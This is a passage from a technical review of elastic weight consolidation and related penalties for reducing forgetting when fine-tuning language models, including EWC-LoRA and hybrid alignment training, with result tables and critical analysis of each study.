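Early studies avoided the problem by protecting an earlier fine-tuning task instead of pretraining. Two groups used EWC in machine translation in 2019. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) then applied it to models that judge whether a sentence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or does not give enough information.

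Models trained on FEVER, a large dataset for this task, had learned to guess some answers from the wording of the claim alone. To correct this, Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned them on about 700 examples from a set that pairs each claim with a passage that supports it and one that refutes it. The table shows accuracy for BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained models used mainly to classify text.

| Training | BERT, FEVER (%) | BERT, paired claims (%) | RoBERTa, FEVER (%) | RoBERTa, paired claims (%) |
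|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| Then plain fine-tuning | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Then uniform penalty | 79.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| Then EWC | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |
| Both datasets merged from the start | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |

EWC reduced BERT's 8.1-point loss on FEVER by 3.4 points and its 12.3-point gain on the new examples by 2.0 points. In all four models that Thorne and Vlachos tested, EWC also preserved significantly more performance on the old task than the uniform penalty did. For RoBERTa, merging the datasets may have been the better choice, since it didn't lower the FEVER score and still produced most of the improvement on the new examples.

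The new examples never had "not enough information" as the right answer, and Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to this change in the mix of labels. Plain fine-tuning taught the models to stop giving that answer, so at least part of the loss was probably suppression of that answer. The effect was more extreme when Thorne and Vlachos trained an older recurrent network on sentence pairs containing antonyms, all labeled "contradiction". The network's accuracy on MultiNLI, a general dataset of sentence pairs, fell to just above chance. EWC reduced the drop, and the network still learned the antonyms almost perfectly.

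Fine-tuning on another set, which required reasoning about numbers, lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 77.9% to 75.4% without EWC and to 76.8% with it. With EWC, the network needed more examples to learn the new skill.

These experiments show how well the penalty preserves performance on an old task when researchers can sample that task's data directly. Thorne and Vlachos recomputed the importances before each pass through the new data, so they needed the old data throughout training.

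### Tiny importances and huge penalty strengths

Thorne and Vlachos settled on λ = 10⁷, a surprisingly large value. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi investigated why pretrained models need such large values. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, then on FEVER. EWC did nothing to prevent forgetting with λ between 1 and 10⁴. It started to work at 10⁵ and gave the best average accuracy at 10⁷.

They attribute this to gradients being small once training has converged, and squaring makes them far smaller. In this experiment, 85.9% of the nonzero importances were below 10⁻¹⁰. If each of BERT's 110 million parameters had an importance of 10⁻¹⁰ and moved by 0.001, each would add 10⁻¹⁶ to the sum, for a total of about 10⁻⁸. At λ = 1,000 the penalty would be about 0.000005, which is negligible next to an ordinary loss. At λ = 10⁷ it would be about 0.05.

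Values this small can also be lost in storage. The smallest positive number that float16 can represent is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so storing these importances in that format would round most of them to zero. The newer 16-bit format, bfloat16, avoids this because it covers a much wider range.

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi proposed two penalties that work with ordinary values of λ. One takes the square root of the whole sum:

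λ √( Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)² + ε )

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the derivative finite at the anchor. The other replaces both squares with absolute values:

λ Σ G_i |θ_i − θ*_i|

where G_i is the average absolute value of the gradient for parameter i.

These penalties also change how the pull on a parameter depends on distance. If every parameter moves twice as far from the anchor, the pull doubles under EWC but stays almost the same under the square-root penalty. Under the absolute penalty, the pull on each parameter is λG_i however far it has moved. In principle, a parameter then stays at its old value unless the slope of the new loss exceeds λG_i, whereas ordinary EWC always lets it move a little.

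| Training | λ | MNLI (%) | FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | – | 83.9 | 67.7 |
| Then FEVER, no penalty | – | 74.9 | 88.2 |
| Then FEVER, uniform penalty | 10⁻² | 75.9 | 88.0 |
| Then FEVER, EWC | 10⁷ | 79.3 | 86.3 |
| Then FEVER, square-root penalty | 10³ | 78.7 | 86.8 |
| Then FEVER, absolute penalty | 1 | 78.7 | 87.2 |
| Both datasets mixed | – | 83.9 | 87.8 |

The rescaled penalties make λ easier to choose but give much the same trade-off as EWC. All three prevented roughly half of the drop in MNLI performance. The uniform penalty prevented only about a tenth of it, which suggests that weighting parameters by importance does help in a pretrained model.

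EWC helped less with VitaminC, a harder fact-checking dataset. When BERT trained on it after FEVER, accuracy on FEVER fell from 87.4% to 75.8%, and EWC raised that only to 78.2%. When BERT trained on it after MNLI, EWC raised the MNLI score from 76.0% to 76.5%. Mixing the datasets gave 87.5% on FEVER and 84.0% on MNLI. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi chose λ by the average accuracy on old and new data, so a stronger penalty could have preserved more accuracy on the old task while reducing it further on the new one.

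### Teaching arithmetic to a small language model

In *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling*, Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2022) tried to protect general language skill. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to fill in the answers to 21,838 addition and subtraction problems. They then fine-tuned the resulting model separately on each of five standard language tasks and tested it. All scores below have a maximum of 1.

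| Starting model | Grammar | Inference | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.483 | 0.807 | 0.880 | 0.897 | 0.874 |
| After arithmetic training | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.752 | 0.876 | 0.400 |
| After arithmetic training with EWC | 0.419 | 0.795 | 0.857 | 0.896 | 0.863 |

EWC preserved most of what arithmetic training otherwise destroyed, and the protected model was as good at arithmetic as the unprotected one. But the size of EWC's benefit may be misleading, because the unprotected model's scores on grammar and inference are about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time, even though it had just been fine-tuned on those tasks. That looks more like a network that has become hard to train than like ordinary forgetting. Sharma and colleagues trained for 50 passes through a small, uniform dataset, and shorter training might have done much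 less damage. They ran each experiment with only two random seeds.

They used λ = 10⁻⁸, fifteen orders of magnitude below the value Thorne and Vlachos chose for a similar model. They found that larger values kept the model from learning arithmetic, but they do not say which data they used to estimate the parameters' importance or how they scaled the estimates, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

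### Lithuanian training with English exam questions as the stand-in

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to a generative model whose original training data they did not have. They trained all the weights of the instruction-tuned, 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma2 to predict the next token in Lithuanian web pages. The pages came from the first tenth of the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus.

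They used the English version of MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, as a stand-in for Google's training data and computed the empirical Fisher on the test's questions. They then trained the model six times, with λ at 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹².

They tested every model on seven benchmarks in both languages. The benchmarks were MMLU and tests of school science (ARC-Easy), mathematical word problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension (Belebele), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande). They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means the model predicts the text better.

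Šliogeris and colleagues plot the scores against λ and summarise them by counting benchmarks, which shows how often the penalty helped but not by how much:

| Penalty strength | English | Lithuanian |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | Accuracy drops sharply, and the model loses much of its mathematics | Accuracy often ends below that of the original model |
| Intermediate values | Less forgetting on all seven benchmarks | Higher accuracy on five of the seven |
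| λ = 10¹² | About the same accuracy as the original model | About the same accuracy as the original model |

EWC did not improve scores on two of the Lithuanian benchmarks, Belebele and TruthfulQA. The gains on the other five are surprising, because a penalty normally makes the new task harder to learn. Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that EWC blocked changes to parameters that hold general knowledge, which the model can also use in Lithuanian. The model can learn Lithuanian from web pages, but they contain less of the material in these tests, so training without EWC could damage that knowledge and not replace it.

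The mathematics result is the most informative about the stand-in, because MMLU includes mathematics only as multiple-choice questions, while GSM8K requires the model to work out an answer. The same group had earlier found that a model lost its mathematical ability after training on the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, which they attribute to the lack of mathematics in that corpus. Gemma2 also lost this ability without the penalty but kept it with λ above 10⁶, so the protection extended beyond the format of the stand-in. English perplexity, measured on question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, also returned towards its original level as λ rose.

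A strong penalty made the fine-tuned model's Lithuanian less fluent. Šliogeris and colleagues measured how well LT-Llama2-13B, which is noted for its grammatical accuracy in Lithuanian, could predict the fine-tuned model's Lithuanian answers. The answers had low perplexity with λ below 10⁹ and higher perplexity above that. Together with the mathematics result, this puts the best compromise for λ between 10⁶ and 10⁹, but they tested no values in between.

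All seven benchmarks use questions whose answers a program can check. The experiment did not test whether Gemma2 could still follow open-ended instructions, hold a conversation and refuse the requests it had learned to refuse. It also did not test a third language. The importances came from English exam questions, so there is little reason to expect that they protected the model's French. The MMLU score is also weak evidence, because the importances came from the same dataset.

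The experiment also does not show how much the importances contributed. Šliogeris and colleagues did not try a uniform penalty, which might also have limited forgetting, and they acknowledge that they did not compare EWC with other methods. Their learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, four times the rate that caused severe forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments on a larger model. Training at a lower rate might have caused much less forgetting even without a penalty.

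### Why the two LoRA matrices need a joint penalty

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which trains only two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product BA to the model's frozen weights. A and B affect the model's behaviour only through this product. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues show that estimating an importance for each entry of A and B, as EWC does for ordinary parameters, therefore gives the wrong estimate of a change's effect.

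The problem already appears with a single weight, whose correction is the product of two numbers, b and a. Let F be the importance of the weight itself. By the chain rule, the gradient for a is b times the gradient for the weight, so the importance of a is b²F. The importance of b is likewise a²F. The separate penalty, with λ = 1, is then

½ ( b²F (change in a)² + a²F (change in b)² )

while the penalty on the weight itself is

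½ F (change in ba)²

Suppose that F is 1 and that a and b are both 1 at the anchor.

| New values | Change in ba | Separate penalty | Penalty on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 |
| a = 1.1, b = 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.010 | 0.00005 |
| a = 1.1, b = 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

The separate penalty is large for a change that leaves the model exactly as it was, and it is the same for two changes whose effects on the weight differ by a factor of 21. It omits the term in the squared change in ba that contains the product of the changes to a and b. Query and key weights in an attention layer cause the same problem for a diagonal penalty.

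Zheng, Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the full update. Their method, EWC-LoRA, uses

(λ/2) Σ F_ij ( (BA)_ij )²

where the sum runs over every entry of the weight matrix and F_ij is the importance of that entry. The training procedure for each new task is:

1. Start a fresh correction, with B at zero and A random.
2. Train A and B on the new task with the penalty above.
3. Estimate the importance of every entry of the full weight matrix from the new task's data. Add it to the running total from earlier tasks, after multiplying that total by 0.9.
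4. Add BA to the weight matrix, which becomes the anchor for the next task, and discard the data.

EWC-LoRA's memory requirement stays the same however many tasks the model learns. But it stores an importance for every weight in the full matrices, which loses some of LoRA's memory savings. With a rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it needs 256 importances for every number it trains. Merging the correction into the weights also prevents a customer from removing it to recover the original model, unless they have kept a copy.

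### Tests of EWC-LoRA on images and text

The comparison between the two penalties comes from image classification, not language. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues started with a vision transformer pretrained on a large set of labelled images. They then trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, split into ten successive tasks of ten classes each. In the table, stability is the share of its best accuracy on earlier tasks that the model retains after the last task. Plasticity is its accuracy on each task just after learning it, relative to a model trained on that task alone.

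| Penalty | Final accuracy (%) | Stability (%) | Plasticity (%) | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 87.6 | 98.9 | 0 |
| Fixed importances, computed beforehand | 83.9 | 93.2 | 94.7 | 1 |
| Separate importances for A and B | 86.4 | 94.2 | 96.5 | 4 |
| Importances for the full update | 87.9 | 94.5 | 98.0 | 6 |

Penalising the full update raised final accuracy by 1.5 points compared with using separate importances. The difference is fairly reliable because the results are averages of five runs, which varied by about 0.6 points. Nearly all of the benefit was in plasticity, since the separate penalty protected old tasks almost as well but blocked more of the new learning. This would happen if it often penalised harmless changes.

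The row for fixed importances represents an earlier way of combining EWC with LoRA. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues say that in 2023 Jiannan Xiang and colleagues computed the importances once, on the pretrained language model, and used them to penalise the update BA during fine-tuning. The image test is not a fair trial of that approach, because it measures how well a model remembers ten tasks it learned after pretraining, whereas Xiang and colleagues wanted to preserve what the original model knew.

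Zheng, Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed importances do worse because they include directions associated with the frozen weights. Their proof casts doubt on this, since it shows that the gradient is the same with respect to the full weight or the update. Fixed importances more likely do worse because they describe the model before it had learned any of the tasks and were never updated.

EWC-LoRA's estimates of parameter importance also become less accurate as tasks accumulate. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues compared the running total with the original values for the oldest tasks. As vectors, the two pointed in increasingly different directions, but the ranking of parameters by importance changed much less.

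This test was easier for EWC than the class-by-class tests in which networks trained with it forgot almost everything. The pretrained network scored 83.0% even with no protection, so there was far less forgetting to prevent. On ImageNet-R, EWC-LoRA reached 72.9%, while the best method, which adds separate modules for each task, reached 78.7%.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues also tested EWC-LoRA on language models, but less thoroughly. They trained T5-large and the instruction-trained, 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on four text-classification datasets in three orders. On T5-large, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.4%, compared with 75.0% for O-LoRA, a method that makes each new correction orthogonal to the earlier ones. On Llama, it averaged 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for O-LoRA and 60.3% for another LoRA method.

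The paper reports no language result for LoRA without a penalty, so we know the gain over rival methods but not how much forgetting the penalty prevented. It also reports no text experiment comparing separate importances with the full update. The algebra applies to any model, but the size of the benefit in a language model is uncertain.

Standard EWC-LoRA also does not protect what the model learned in pretraining. The running total of importances starts at zero unless a developer supplies an estimate, so the penalty does nothing during the first task. To protect a language model's general abilities, a developer would have to start with importances estimated from text that stands in for the pretraining data, as Šliogeris and colleagues did.

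### What a stronger penalty costs

A sweep over λ shows how retention and learning trade off in a generative model. In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rank-8 LoRA corrections to train GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on eight kinds of text in sequence, with 200,000 tokens of each. The texts included medical abstracts, financial text and fiction. After each kind of text, they estimated importance from 64 training sequences and added the penalty to all later training.

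In the table, the first column of results is the average change in perplexity on each kind of text just after the model trained on it. The next gives the average change on the first seven kinds at the end of the whole sequence. Both compare the model with the original GPT-2, so a negative number is an improvement. The last column is the difference between the two, which roughly measures how much of the improvement later training undid. (It is only rough because one average covers eight kinds of text and the other seven.)

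| λ | Just after training (%) | At the end (%) | Undone later (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24.3 | +11.7 | 36 |
| 10³ | −24.1 | +3.3 | 27 |
| 10⁴ | −21.5 | −5.3 | 16 |
| 10⁵ | −14.7 | −11.7 | 3 |

Without a penalty, the model ended up worse on the earlier texts than it had been before any fine-tuning. At λ = 10³, EWC removed most of that harm and barely reduced new learning. Raising λ from 10³ to 10⁴ improved the final result on earlier texts by 8.6 points but reduced new learning by 2.6 points. Raising it again to 10⁵ improved the result on earlier texts by another 6.4 points but reduced new learning by a further 6.8.

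Yao and colleagues call the middle column of results forgetting. The model did forget at λ = 10⁴, even though the value there is negative. It was still better at the earlier texts than the original GPT-2, but it had lost about three-quarters of what it had gained on them. It kept most of its gains only at λ = 10⁵, where they were much smaller.

Yao and colleagues ran the sweep to compare EWC with their own method, which rescales existing weights instead of adding a correction. Their method scored −17.3% and −13.4%, both better than EWC's scores at λ = 10⁵. They tried only three penalty strengths for EWC, so its best compromise may lie between them.

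EWC barely helped in Wiest's similar test on Qwen2.5-3B. Perplexity may explain part of the difference, because small changes in probability affect it even when a model's answers stay the same. The tasks and models also differed. Both experiments assigned importances to the entries of the LoRA matrices, so a penalty on the full update might have achieved a better balance.

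## A modified version for alternating instruction and preference training

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models* that the objectives of instruction training and preference training conflict, so a model trained on them in sequence may not do well at both. Their method, hybrid alignment training, alternates between the two and uses a modified EWC penalty to keep each from undoing the other.

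The paper cites the alignment tax in InstructGPT as evidence of the conflict. But the scores that fell were mostly for abilities GPT-3 had from pretraining, so the drop does not show that preference training made the model worse at following instructions.

### Which stage does more damage

Later measurements suggest that preference training does little harm to instruction following and can repair it. *CapTrack* covers seven released chat models that the researchers trained further on legal and medical material. After more instruction training on the legal data, the Llama models scored 13.5% lower at following instructions than on release. Subsequent DPO reduced this drop to 1.7%. Under matched conditions, scores fell by an average of 12.7% after instruction training and 2.7% after DPO.

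*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning caused negligible forgetting in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

Instruction training may do more damage because it changes the weights more. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning changed the parameters much more than reinforcement learning did, in every layer. It proposes that the larger changes overwrite the smaller ones, and that the effect might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes. If the proposal is right, a method that alternates between instruction and preference training would benefit most from protecting what the model learned in preference training while it trains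 on instructions.

### A proof that training in sequence can fail

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen et al., 2024) proves that instruction and preference training, done one after the other, can leave a model short of the best compromise between the two objectives, however long each stage lasts. The theorem covers DPO followed by instruction training, which is the order used when a customer fine-tunes a finished chat model.

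The proof uses a model with a single parameter, one preference example and one instruction example. The losses are

L_pref = log(1 + exp(θ/2 + 5))
L_inst = log(1 + exp(−θ/2))

Lowering θ reduces the preference loss, and raising it reduces the instruction loss. If both losses count equally, the best θ is −5, where each loss is 2.58. Training starts at θ = 0, and a long enough DPO stage takes θ below −10, where the preference loss is under 0.7. The same number of instruction steps then brings θ back to 0 or higher, where the preference loss is at least 5.0 and the average of the two losses is at least 0.25 above its minimum.

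The theorem shows only that such datasets exist. Its two examples require different values of the model's only parameter, but a language model has billions of parameters, and some setting of them may fit both examples. Fernando and colleagues looked for conflicts in the real datasets they used by matching similar prompts and comparing the responses. Some responses differed sharply, but the matched prompts were mostly similar in sentence structure rather than meaning, and the researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

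The remedy, ALRIGHT, mixes the two kinds of training step by step. At each step, the model trains on either preferences or instructions, chosen at random with odds the developer sets. On average, these steps follow the gradient of a weighted sum of the two losses. Under the same simplifying assumptions, the gap to the best compromise between the losses shrinks towards zero as training continues.

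MAXRIGHT chooses which objective to train on by comparing their losses rather than drawing at random. It calculates how far each loss is above the lowest value that training on that objective alone can reach, weights the two gaps, and trains on the objective with the larger weighted gap. Computing both losses at every step is slow, so a faster version computes them only at intervals and uses stored values in between.

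Fernando and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3 8B with LoRA, using GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's responses with those in a preference dataset. When both kinds of training had equal weight, the model trained in sequence won 65.6% of the comparisons, against 85.8% for ALRIGHT and 86.1% for MAXRIGHT. The model trained by minimising the weighted sum directly won 84.2%, but its training took up to 58% longer than training in sequence. All four models scored between 72.7% and 73.4% on the MMLU knowledge test, so the order of training affected the style and quality of the models' responses much more than it affected their knowledge.

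Neither method uses EWC. Each needs both datasets throughout training, and so does hybrid alignment training. *SRFT* (Fu et al., 2026) applies the same idea to reasoning models, combining supervised and reinforcement learning in a single stage.

### When one set of preferences follows another

Whether later training erases earlier preferences depends heavily on the data. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one preference objective and then on another. They used four datasets, each with two objectives, and tried both orders. Both stages were preference training, so the experiment does not measure what happens to instruction training.

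Accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the model widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, compared with the original Llama model. A model that has learned nothing therefore scores 50%.

| Dataset | Trained first | Trained second | Accuracy on the earlier objective, after its own stage (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 |
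| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4 | 84.1 |

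On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training removed more than half of the model's helpfulness gains, but helpfulness training did not reduce harmlessness. Harmlessness is a very strong signal in that dataset, as its 95.6% accuracy shows. On UltraFeedback, neither training order caused overall forgetting, probably because the two objectives reward similar responses. Training on instruction following alone already raised honesty accuracy to 84.3%.

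The helpfulness result on PKU-SafeRLHF also depends on the measure. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, but the average gap between preferred and rejected responses rose from 0.62 to 1.23. Some pairs must therefore have improved a great deal while more pairs fell below the original model. When Bhandari and colleagues divided each log-probability by the response's length, about half the pairs improved during harmlessness training and half got worse.

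Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two objectives. In all eight runs the gradients were nearly at right angles, with average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. To first order, a step at right angles to the old gradient leaves the old loss unchanged, so they suspect that forgetting came from indirect drift rather than direct opposition. That would favor EWC, which is designed to limit damage due to curvature.

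But the measurement is rough, because they sampled the gradients only five to eight times per run, and only for the LoRA parameters. Even a small cosine can be meaningful with so many parameters, since two random directions in a space of 84 million dimensions, the size of their LoRA correction, typically have a cosine of about 0.0001. The run with the most negative cosine, helpfulness followed by harmlessness on HH-RLHF, also had the largest fall in accuracy.

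### How hybrid alignment training works

Hybrid alignment training alternates in large blocks, where ALRIGHT can switch at every step. Reasoning models now commonly alternate in a similar way between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*. The procedure of Wang and colleagues is:

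1. Divide the instruction data and the preference data into N parts each.
2. Train on the first part of the instruction data with the ordinary loss.
3. Save the parameters as the anchor, and compute importances from how far the parameters moved during instruction training.
4. Train on the first part of the preference data, using PPO or DPO plus the EWC penalty.
5. Save a new anchor, and compute importances from how far the parameters moved during preference training.
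6. Train on the next part of the instruction data with the penalty, and continue in this way until both datasets run out.

The two losses are therefore

L_pref + (λ/2) Σ F_i^inst (θ_i − θ_i^inst)²
L_inst + (λ/2) Σ F_i^pref (θ_i − θ_i^pref)²

where F^inst and θ^inst are the importances and anchor saved after instruction training, and F^pref and θ^pref are those saved after preference training. Each anchor is simply the point where the current block begins. The importances take in all the earlier blocks of the other kind, because Wang and colleagues add up the movement from each of them. The last block is always preference training.

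EWC normally makes up for missing data, but here the developer has both datasets and returns to each of them N times, with new examples each time. The penalty only has to limit how much one block undoes before training returns to the other objective.

### Importance from the distance moved

The importances in hybrid alignment training do not come from the Fisher information. Wang and colleagues treat a whole group of parameters as one unit, which most naturally means a weight matrix, and measure the mean squared change of its entries during a block:

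C_i = average of (value before − value after)²

They then convert these numbers into importances with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

F_i = F_max · exp(C_i) / Σ exp(C_k)

F_max is the total importance of all units. Wang and colleagues call it the maximum value of F, but a unit would reach it only if all the others had an importance of zero.

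This calculation takes little compute because it needs only the parameters from before and after the block, with no old examples or extra gradients. It also stores one importance value per unit instead of one per parameter. Treating the units that moved furthest as the most important makes some sense, since moving them back would undo the block's largest changes.

However, the distance a parameter moves is a poor guide to how sensitive the loss is to it. Suppose two parameters start with the same slope of 1, but the first has a curvature of 10 and the second has a curvature of 0.1. To reach the minimum, the first moves 0.1 and the second moves 10. Their squared movements are 0.01 and 100, so the formula protects the second far more, even though moving it again would raise the loss only slightly. Fisher information would rank the first higher. Synaptic intelligence also tracks movement but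 avoids this error by dividing by the squared distance.

A unit that was already well suited to following instructions before the training began would also hardly move. The formula would therefore count it as unimportant even if the model relies on it, because the formula can only identify what a block changed.

### Why the importances are almost equal

The ranking may not matter much, because the softmax makes the importances nearly identical. Wang and colleagues do not report the values of C_i, but their training settings limit how large C_i can be. The following calculation is not in their paper. It assumes an optimiser like Adam, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step.

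Instruction training used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, batches of 64 and three passes through the data. The dialogue task has 10,000 instruction examples, so training takes about 470 steps. A parameter that moved in the same direction at every step would travel 470 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0047, or about 0.00002 when squared. The summarisation task has more data, so its limit is higher.

| | Dialogue | Summarisation |
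|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples | 10,000 | 123,169 |
| Training steps | 469 | 5,773 |
| Furthest a parameter can move | 0.0047 | 0.058 |
| Largest possible C_i | 0.00002 | 0.0033 |
| Largest possible ratio between two importances | 1.00002 | 1.003 |

In the dialogue task, the most important unit can therefore be at most 0.002% more important than the least important one. Even if every step were ten times as large, the difference would be about 0.2%. For one unit to be twice as important as another, their values of C_i would have to differ by 0.69, and the parameters in the more important unit would have to move by a root mean square of at least 0.83, nearly 180 times the limit in the table.

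As written, the formula gives every unit about the same importance, F_max divided by the number of units, so the modified EWC penalizes changes to all units about equally. The released code might rescale C_i before the softmax, which would make the importances differ more. Ecosyste.ms' *deepspeed-chat-extension* page describes that code as an extension of Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat and dates its last update to July 2024.

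The strength of the pull is also unclear, because the formula does not specify how to compute the squared change for a unit with millions of entries. DPO on the dialogue data runs for 625 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so no parameter can move much more than 0.0006. If the penalty averages the squared changes within each unit, as C_i does, then with λ at 1 and F_max at 50 it can reach only about 0.00001. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so such a penalty would have no practical effect. If the penalty adds up the squared changes instead, it is about 23 million times larger for the 7-billion-parameter model, assuming that each of its 291 weight matrices and vectors is a unit, and could be a strong constraint.

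### Results on summaries and dialogue

Wang and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models summarised Reddit posts in one task and responded to varied instructions in the other. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer from the test set. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's output.

| Model | Preference method | Summaries, two stages | Summaries, hybrid | Dialogue, two stages | Dialogue, hybrid |
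|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | PPO | 63.8 | 72.5 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| 7B | DPO | 61.4 | 70.6 | 54.2 | 58.1 |
| 13B | PPO | 71.7 | 78.8 | 61.2 | 62.3 |
| 13B | DPO | 69.4 | 74.9 | 64.3 | 67.5 |

Hybrid training scored higher in all eight comparisons. The gains on summaries, between 5.5 and 9.2 points, are probably real. With 655 test posts, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.5 points if the two results are independent. The gains on dialogue are between 1.2 and 3.9 points, with a standard error of nearly 3, so none is convincing on its own. The paper also gives two different dialogue win rates for the 7B model with hybrid training and PPO, 57.1% in this comparison and 61.5% in a later one.

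A variant that froze the 20% of parameters with the highest importances, instead of penalising changes to them, did worse than the full method in every comparison. On 13B dialogue with PPO it scored 56.4%, below even ordinary two-stage training. Wang and colleagues explain that freezing leaves fewer parameters to learn with. Freezing depends only on the ranking of the importances, so it still selects particular parameters when the values are almost equal. This comparison therefore does not show whether the penalty benefits from unequal importances.

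When Wang and colleagues trained on both objectives at once by adding a PPO loss to instruction training, the 7B model's win rate on summaries was 18.9%, compared with 53.2% for instruction training alone. Fernando and colleagues got good results from combining the two losses, but they used DPO. PPO trains the model on its own responses, which may be too poor early in instruction training for the model to learn much from them.

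### Removing the penalty or the alternation

Wang and colleagues tested which part of the method helps by removing one part at a time from the 7B dialogue model with DPO. They scored the results with GPT-4 and with PandaLM, a language model trained to judge which of two responses is better.

| Training | GPT-4 win rate (%) | PandaLM score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 43.1 | 43.6 |
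| Two stages, no penalty | 53.8 | 70.0 |
| Two stages with the penalty | 56.9 | 70.5 |
| Alternation, no penalty | 54.8 | 67.5 |
| Alternation with the penalty | 60.1 | 75.8 |

Taken at face value, the results show that alternation and the EWC penalty work only in combination. Alternation alone did no better than ordinary two-stage training, and the penalty alone added 3.1 points on one measure and 0.5 on the other. Together they added about 6 points on both. But these scores come from only 200 prompts, which Wang and colleagues had also used to choose the method's settings. With that few prompts, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 5 points, roughly the same as the 5.3-point drop when EWC was removed from the full method.

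Alternation alone achieved surprisingly little, since ALRIGHT uses only alternation and raised win rates by 20 points or more. The size of the blocks may explain this. With two blocks of each kind, every block is still a long stage of training on one objective, and the model can forget a lot before it trains on the other again. ALRIGHT switches so often that neither objective is absent for long. Yet when Wang and colleagues divided the dialogue data into one to five parts, too many parts made the model worse, which they attribute to having too few examples in each. The two studies used different data and tests, and neither tried the full range between a few large blocks and a switch at every step.

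The ablation also lacks a run with a uniform penalty, which would have shown whether the importances contribute anything. Another result suggests that they contribute little. When Wang and colleagues replaced their importances with the empirical Fisher of the original EWC, the win rate on the dialogue test set was 58.3%, against 58.1% with their own version. Two very different ways of assigning importance gave nearly the same win rate, as one would expect if the penalty helps mainly by keeping the model near the anchor.

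Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess some of the settings. For dialogue, the main text gives the number of parts as 2 and the best F_max as 50, while the appendix gives 10 and 100.

### Signs of forgetting in the human ratings

All these scores measure the quality of the final model's output, not how much the model forgot. A direct test would record the loss on held-out instruction examples before and after each block of preference training, with and without the penalty. Fernando and colleagues tracked both losses in this way for their own methods, but Wang and colleagues did not.

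Their closest evidence is a set of human ratings that score separate qualities of the 13B model's responses, with higher scores being better. Scores for three of these qualities fell when preference training followed instruction training.

| Training | Accuracy of summaries | Fluency of dialogue | Accuracy of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 4.91 | 8.84 | 7.77 |
| Followed by PPO | 4.63 | 8.39 | 7.62 |
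| Hybrid with PPO | 4.83 | 8.80 | 7.70 |
| Followed by DPO | 4.45 | 8.67 | 7.13 |
| Hybrid with DPO | 5.01 | 8.79 | 7.80 |

In all six cases, hybrid training recovered at least half of the loss. This fits the idea that ordinary preference training damaged something the model had learned from instruction training, and that the hybrid method protected it. But the ratings have no error estimates, and some differences are less than a tenth of a point. Preference training may also have changed the model's style without reducing its ability to be accurate. For instance, a reward model that favours longer or more confident summaries could lead the model to include more false statements.

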